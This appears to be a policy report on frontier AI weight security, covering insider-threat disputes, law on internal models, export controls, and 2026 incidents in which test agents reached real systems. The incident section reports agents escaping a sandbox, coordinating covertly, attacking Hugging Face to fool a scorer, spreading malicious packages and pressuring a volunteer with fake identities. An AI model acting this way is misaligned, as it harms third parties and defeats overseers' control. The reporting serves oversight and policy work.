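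Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological danger it was concerned about came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and the few employees able to steal the weights hardly changed that risk. Second, it worried mainly that models that automate research would themselves sabotage the company's work. The second reason now looks dated. A state would have a strong interest in a model that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's current policy recommends SL4 once a model can automate that research, partly because of the risk of theft by states.

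The definition caused a public argument in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) cited Anthropic's promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage. Anthropic runs its models in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff could alter the access logs, redirect traffic to a machine of their choice, and copy the weights from that machine's memory. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think it was being especially reckless.

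Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to its cloud environments without exception. He later pointed to the May change. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives was outside the policy's scope. He thought it natural to count people with authorised access as insiders even if they work for a partner, because they are few and carefully vetted. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

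Habryka thought almost everyone else would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, when most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. If one person in 500 were a spy or had a hijacked account, a group of 75 would contain 0.15 such people on average, and a group of 2,500 would contain five.

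Karnofsky rejected the larger figure because he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies were authorised to access the weights. He later said that he considered Anthropic well protected against cloud staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. This leaves a much narrower disagreement over whether Anthropic could stop a provider that controls the building, the cameras and the logs. The two men could not settle this in public because Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with partners.

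Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. This is one person's guess, and it seems high because discovery would ruin a cloud business worth far more than a competitor's model. A state recruiting a data centre technician is a more plausible threat. Confidential computing would help against both threats.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. The July 2026 version mentions "malicious employees and other insiders" in its recommendations, but it doesn't define insiders or specify whether they include cloud staff. A law requiring protection against "insider threats" would lead to the same argument unless it listed who counts as an insider.

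### The December assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. The reviews placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites two people familiar with the matter for the rating and says Reuters could not independently verify the report.

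Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could also slow model development. She wanted the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to.

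Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Lack of access would be a serious objection to any precise rating, because an outside assessor can sometimes show that a defence is missing but has to see the systems to know whether a defence works.

The objection matters less for the general conclusion, which Anthropic's report also supports. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including those with access to the weights, but Anthropic excludes that group from the threats ASL-3 covers. By its own account, Anthropic falls somewhat short of SL3, unless it protects the weights better than it promises. Neither ASL-3 nor SL3 covers states. The anonymous sources, Rosen and Anthropic therefore agree on the main point, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put developers at about the third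 level.

There is less public evidence about OpenAI. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into the company with help from Claude. RAND assumes that an SL3 attacker has ten experienced professionals, so a break-in by three people is embarrassing. But getting into a company's systems is only one step towards stealing its model weights, and most companies have some systems that a good small team could enter.

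### Three ways to check a developer

The easiest way to compare developers is to score what they publish. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. The Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index has outside experts grade companies on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

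Scores like these put some pressure on companies to write better policies, but they are weak evidence of how well a company protects its weights from theft. They rate published policies, which a company may not follow, and a company with well-protected weights would score badly if it published nothing. Most of SaferAI's criteria also concern risk management in general, so a developer could raise its total score considerably without making its weights any safer.

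A company's report on itself draws on better information than an outside review. Nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have known about the unmonitored agents or the simple ways to disable monitoring. However, the company chooses what to include, so its reassurances are less believable than admissions that damage its reputation. Anthropic's statement that it can't stop sophisticated state attackers is therefore better evidence about its security than its list of ten controls.

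Giving outside reviewers inside access combines independence with good information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February report, is one example. METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

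A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic reported that all of them were less severe than those it already knew about. Mowshowitz realised that this meant worse weaknesses already existed. Such an attack tests whether a control works, which neither a policy nor a score can do.

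Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewer would see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and would comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic did not think Model 2 had crossed the threshold, so the August report did not require review. The trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for a review anyway, but had not.

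Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it follows its policy. The check covers procedure, not results, so it might confirm that the company published its risk report on time without examining whether the egress limit works.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of gaps would help thieves, and Anthropic's models might learn from it how to evade monitoring. But Anthropic also redacts commercially sensitive text, and readers can't always tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous gap or an embarrassing one. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. This makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people who could object if the public version were misleading. METR's published review covered automated research, not weight security, so readers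 can't use it to judge whether the six hidden caveats are serious.

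## What present laws require for models used internally

Until recently, a developer that broke its own security promises risked little beyond harm to its reputation. Laws in California and the EU now carry penalties, and New York's will from January 2027. The two state laws clearly cover models used only inside the company, but they let each developer choose its level of security. The EU's AI Act requires adequate security, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that only the developer uses. No US federal statute seems to set general security requirements for such models. The strongest federal action so far, an export-control order in June 2026, restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality.

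### California

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 adds the computing used for fine-tuning to the original total, so a helpful-only version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. It does not count a small model trained from scratch on biological data as a frontier model, even if that model is dangerous.

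Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement covers Anthropic's Model 2, as well as research variants from the day they are created. But the law sets no minimum level of security. A company could comply by promising only RAND's SL2 and providing it. The state's attorney general could sue a company that promised SL4 but provided SL3, for up to $1 million per violation.

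This gives a careful lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague, but the incentive is probably weak because the penalty is small. The maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. It was $10 million until a late amendment, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to address both "internal or external parties", which avoids the argument between Habryka and Anthropic's Karnofsky over who counts as an insider. A company can't leave out a group by moving it from one category to the other, but it could still admit that its defences won't stop that group.

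The security provision covers only weights, so a framework could leave out algorithmic secrets, stored outputs and access to the running model. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 neither changed nor moved any weights, so a company could satisfy this provision without addressing that kind of breach.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but stolen weights qualify only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied Model 2 and quietly used it to speed up its own country's AI research, nobody would be hurt, at least at first, and SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell anyone. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to keep the government informed. The law also would not have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, which the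 company kept from the FBI.

The provisions on internal use are stronger. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most used "deploy" loosely enough to cover use inside the company. California defined the word narrowly, as giving a model to a third party, and dealt with internal use separately. A developer there must assess the risk of catastrophe from its internal models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It must also have a process for reviewing its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't define.

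The summaries are confidential, and the office may show them only to staff who need them. That seems right, since a description of what an internal model can do is worth stealing. But the public sees only the general framework, because companies don't have to publish detailed reports until they deploy a model to others. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company could follow these rules and still leave readers unable to tell which of its controls have exceptions, as Anthropic did with the six hidden caveats in its August report.

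SB 53 barely restricts capability exploration. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can bring in testers before publishing anything. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Without this exception, researchers who build model organisms might create reportable incidents in their normal work.

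The law also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the authorities or their superiors about a catastrophic danger or a violation. Legislators removed contractors from this protection late in the process, though contractors may be the first to notice a vendor's poor security.

### New York

New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds, the same wording on unreleased weights, and the same rule that companies must report stolen weights only after death or injury. But New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" security, while California requires only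 a description of how it "approaches" security.

New York also has stricter reporting rules. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and they need the regulator's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The largest difference is that a developer has to register. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Because developing or operating a model is enough, a company that never released one would still have to file. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models.

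The new office may matter more than the statute's wording because it can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office could probably require companies to explain how each of their security controls works. It is less likely to have the power to order a company to adopt a control, because the statute's examples of additional requirements all concern reporting and publishing information.

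The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a developer could exempt a sensitive model by keeping it away from its New York staff and servers. That would be easy for a company with only a small sales office there, but inconvenient for one with many researchers.

### Europe's duty to secure

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's explanatory recitals mention securing algorithms as well as weights, so the duty may extend to some algorithmic secrets. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able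 to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "adequate" is vague, but companies can make it more precise by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not conclusively prove it.

Under the Code, a company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't mention a RAND security level, and a company might argue that something like SL3 is enough. Anthropic would find that argument hard to make. It has said publicly that it can't stop sophisticated state attackers and that its models are becoming more attractive to steal, so it can hardly claim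 not to expect such attackers.

The company must then take measures that meet the goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies must also let only necessary staff into data centres, inspect those sites for unauthorised people and devices, train employees to recognise insider threats, and run models in sandboxes. A sample company framework by METR (2025), based on the Code, adds encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored internal access to them.

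Of these measures, background checks have the limits that matter most in practice. The Code requires checks for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage those weights. Anthropic's data-labelling contractors used the running models, not the weights, so most would probably not have needed a check.

These protections start before release and continue until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. As open models improve, more models become exempt, which should make old models easier for researchers to work with. But a literal reading might also exempt a variant trained on biological data that is worse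 than an open model at nearly everything but better at designing a virus. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which favours protecting such a model.

The Code requires some testing and leaves considerable room for more. A signatory has to run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at points it sets in advance based on, for instance, training compute or the number of people with access. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Companies may phase in the security measures as capabilities grow, so an early, weak version need not meet the strictest rules. None of the measures bans helpful-only models or experiments on weights. Limiting unmonitored access would affect researchers most, but they could usually keep working if the company logged what they did.

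### Is an internal model on the market?

All of this depends on whether the Act covers a model with no outside users. It regulates general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, which sounds as though it excludes Model 2. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an MIT study of how laws treat internal models, set out a way to bring it in:

1. The company connects the model to its code, tools and computers. The result is an "AI system", which the Act treats separately from the model inside it.
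2. Staff begin using the system. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use".
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models, including security, therefore apply.

This argument is reasonable, but its third step rests on a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties by themselves. Part of Recital 97 also counts against the argument, because it would exempt models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the argument probably still holds for frontier models.

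The Act's geographic scope may be a bigger problem. Kwon and Casper's argument concerns systems that a company puts into service in the EU. A developer that let only its American offices use a model, and kept the model's output there, would have a decent case that the Act didn't apply.

### The research exemption

Even if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the Act exempts some research. Kwon and Casper read the exemption narrowly, with Article 2(6) excluding only systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", such as model organisms or tools for studying a model's internal workings. Using a model to help build the company's next product is commercial work, even if the engineers call it research. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system goes into service, but only until someone inside or outside the company relies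 on the system.

The broader reading treats almost everything before a public launch as research. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems, the Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing beyond the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives them some support, because it leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A company whose staff are still improving a model every day can say it is still developing it. But Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so even this reading may not cover a test that reaches systems outside the company.

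The narrow reading fits Model 2 better. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily to write code and generate data, and if that counts as only prototyping, a company could call its internal use prototyping indefinitely. The broad reading is more persuasive for a new model in its first week, when a few researchers are testing what it can do.

Under the narrow reading, a developer has to secure a general-purpose model once staff use it for ordinary work, and any capability tests on it take place under that security. Purpose-built research models remain outside the Act, so the Act doesn't require a company to secure even a research model that it has deliberately trained to deceive people. A helpful-only copy of a commercial model is a harder case, because the company didn't develop the underlying model solely for science.

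Under the broad reading, researchers could test as they liked until launch, and the company would have no duty under the Act to protect the weights before then, which would give a thief months to steal an unreleased model. Both readings are flawed because they exempt the researcher's model from security requirements along with everything else. A better exemption would free research from premarket paperwork but keep the duty to guard the weights, since most security measures do not stop an experiment.

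Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

### Washington's voluntary framework and buying rules

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary mechanism for AI companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order also calls on agencies to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Lawfare reported in October that the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

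This access comes before a release, so it doesn't cover models that the company never plans to release. The order also doesn't seem to require developers to protect weights. In early November, the administration was still refusing to publish information about the framework, so outsiders can't rule out that officials have privately asked for more.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it acquires and to put them into its contracts. The requirements are supposed to cover insiders, suppliers, tampering and theft. They could lead a contractor to improve the systems that hold all its models. But they would bind a company only if it sold AI to the Pentagon, and a company that supplied one model would probably not have to apply them to another that it used only for its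 own research.

### When showing a colleague a model is an export

US export law covers information as well as goods. A company that emails controlled chip designs from California to Toronto has exported them to Canada. If it shows the same designs to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the law may treat that as an export too. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa usually is.

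On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied this rule to AI models. His letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which the government considered a grave problem and Anthropic considered a minor one. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

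On June 26, Lutnick again allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, which has no filters on hacking. Their use of Fable 5, the same model with those filters, still required a licence. He withdrew the remaining restrictions four days later, on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

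The letter was unusual because it applied to all foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends companies private "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement immediately. These letters normally concern particular buyers, such as Chinese chip companies suspected of links to weapons programmes. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

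Whether the order was legal depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. An employee from India who loads them onto a machine to study their structure has received them, unlike a customer typing questions. The Harvard essay agrees that the employee's access is probably a release.

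Whether export controls cover access to the running model is much more doubtful. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada also sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

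Commerce could reply that distillation turns access into a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering. Someone can laboriously reconstruct source code from an ordinary program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude such programs. The comparison seems to understate the risk, since large-scale copying is more than theoretical after Alibaba's campaign against Claude. Even so, that risk is a poor reason to treat one employee's questions as an export.

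A model's outputs might separately qualify as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that working instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition. But the June letter restricted the models themselves, not particular outputs.

In some ways, export controls apply more easily to an internal model than to a public one. The regulations exempt software that its owner has widely distributed. That exemption might have helped Anthropic with Fable 5, but nobody has distributed Model 2. Many of Model 2's users also work directly with weights, where the case for a deemed export is strongest. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the letter, a company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems, even inside the United States.

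Such a rule would be a crude defence against theft. It would restrict access by nationality, so a citizen working for a foreign intelligence service would keep access while a loyal Canadian tester would lose it. It would not require limits on outbound data, two-party approval or logging. It could also damage capability exploration more than anything in the California, New York or EU texts, because a company can't replace specialists quickly. Rozenshtein notes that controlling the weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

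No such restriction applies to Anthropic's two models now. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick's announcement explicitly ended the licence requirement for deemed exports as well. A Biden-era rule would have put some model weights on the published control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Still, Commerce could send another letter at any time, so a developer planning a long project with foreign researchers can't know whether those researchers will be able to finish it.

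### Kwon and Casper's gaps, eleven months later

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how the European and American rules deal with internal models: the rules' scope is unclear, assessments can't keep up with changing models, and regulators don't know what companies are running. They were concerned with oversight in general, and for theft, some of these gaps matter much more than others.

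Unclear scope remains the main problem in Europe, where the research exemption could determine whether a model has any legal protection before launch. It matters less in the United States than Kwon and Casper's discussion might suggest. They are right that neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, but that term affects when a company must review a model's risks, while the security provisions cover the unreleased weights of every frontier model, however many people use it. New York's regulator can also define the term by rule once the law takes effect.

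Their worry about changing models is still justified. They imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training, tools and connections every day in February. No single change seems large enough to report, yet by March the model may be much more capable. Quarterly summaries would reveal this late or not at all, and the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. The EU Code is better because it ties evaluations to events such as added computing power, but it also relies on the company's judgement.

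Companies can partly close this gap for model weights by storing every version of a model behind the same controls, so that a new version is protected however much it has changed. The gap remains where security depends on capability, as it does in most developers' policies, because a model can become capable enough to need stronger security between two tests.

The information gap has narrowed least. Regulators can't easily ask for details of a model they don't know exists. New York's registry will identify developers but not their models, and California has no registry. In Europe, companies must submit detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission receives mainly a general description of the company's procedures. The Code does require signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model is never released, which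 makes it much better than the state laws at revealing a theft that would otherwise stay secret.

The Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself in August 2026. But it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October after the companies had already disclosed incidents, an example of the dependence on outside signals that Kwon and Casper described. It may also lack the people to do more. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody in the unit had the job of monitoring frontier AI.

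Anthropic announced Model 2 in a report that its own policy required. California may have learned of the model earlier through a confidential summary, but that summary would have contained the company's conclusions but not its test results, and SB 53 gives the state no way to check those conclusions. Regulators would need a list of significant internal models, including research variants, to judge whether the company was guarding the right ones. Such a list would take developers fairly little work and would not restrict any experiments, though the regulator would have to guard it well.

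| Law or order | Covers internal use? | Security duty | Room for testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Describe and follow own practices for unreleased weights | Wide | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | The same, in more detail | Wide | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Depends on the research exemption | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
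| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for models within the Act | Stop the attackers named in the company's Security Goal | Wide, with some tests required | None of its own |
| June 2026 executive order | Apparently not, without a planned release | None apparent | Unaffected | None apparent |
| Defence act for 2026 | Only through Pentagon contracts | Contract requirements | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
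| Export order of June 12, 2026 (withdrawn) | Yes, for foreign staff using two models | Licence before access | None for foreign staff without a licence | $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |

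## Incidents in which capability tests reached outside systems

The laws in California, New York and Europe leave developers a lot of freedom to test dangerous models. Most of this testing harms nobody, but in the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real organisations and people who had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, all reported cases.

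### Why hacking tests are risky

To measure how well a model can hack, testers reduce its safeguards, run the same test many times and sometimes connect it to the internet. Each step makes the measurement more accurate, but also makes a flaw in the sandbox more dangerous.

Testers switch off a public model's filters because the filters would block much of a hacking test. They often also leave out the instructions and software that a finished product puts around the model, which can matter even more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack out-of-bounds systems during a hacking test.

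Testers need many runs because a model may solve a hard problem only occasionally. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of missing the ability. More runs also make accidents more likely. If one run in 10,000 goes outside the test's limits, the risk of an incident is 1% over 100 runs, but an incident is almost certain over 100,000.

Internet access makes a test more realistic because human hackers can download tools and look things up. A model tested offline may appear weaker than it is. But once an agent is online, its own training and the people monitoring it may be almost the only safeguards that keep it from reaching a stranger's computer.

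### OpenAI: a barrier that failed

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network. They escaped by exploiting flaws in that service that its maker didn't know about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, so the escape was mainly due to a barrier failing rather than somebody forgetting a setting.

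Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone but had found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

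The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

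Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents also downloaded four of its private code repositories. Most of the attack came from an OpenAI research model that only a few staff used and that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, played a smaller part.

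OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw some of them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop. The agents then crashed the software service on July 4 by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day the agents were online again, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

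Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

At least one secret left OpenAI when, according to its technical report, the agents sent an outside site a signing key that they could use to forge administrator credentials for the internal software service. On July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for several cloud systems, including one that stores secrets. They may also have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI does not describe any theft of model weights and found no effect on customer data.

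### Anthropic: a connection left open

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude might have got online. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six used test environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Because of this configuration error, Claude did not have to bypass any barrier to get online.

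In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

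Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a low rate. But the earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. The first search also missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later decided that Claude had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have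 stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

No weights or company secrets seem to have left Anthropic. The tests in its July report ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, and Claude did not try to copy itself elsewhere.

### AISI: access given on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates may not mean much, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

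That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When it met resistance, it used invented identities to pressure a project volunteer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI reports no loss of weights or secrets. In some runs, configuration errors produced faulty instructions that made the task look impossible unless the agent went out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, although AISI had not told them to leave real people alone.

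These differences matter for anyone writing rules, because a careful check of the settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not have closed AISI's open connection, which was intentional. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed the same check.

### Anthropic's rules as a model for regulation

On August 31, Anthropic published rules for hacking tests that address all three kinds of failure:

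- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model being tested, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them.
- Testers check the settings before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. They also ask the model to try to escape, offline and under close supervision.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions the test allows and where the network boundary is. It tells the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none, since a false claim can make real systems look simulated.
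- A live monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside the written scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

Every outside organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must commit to these rules, and Anthropic says it follows them too. If a partner needs internet access for a test, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Conditions for partners also make sense as protection against theft, because outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April.

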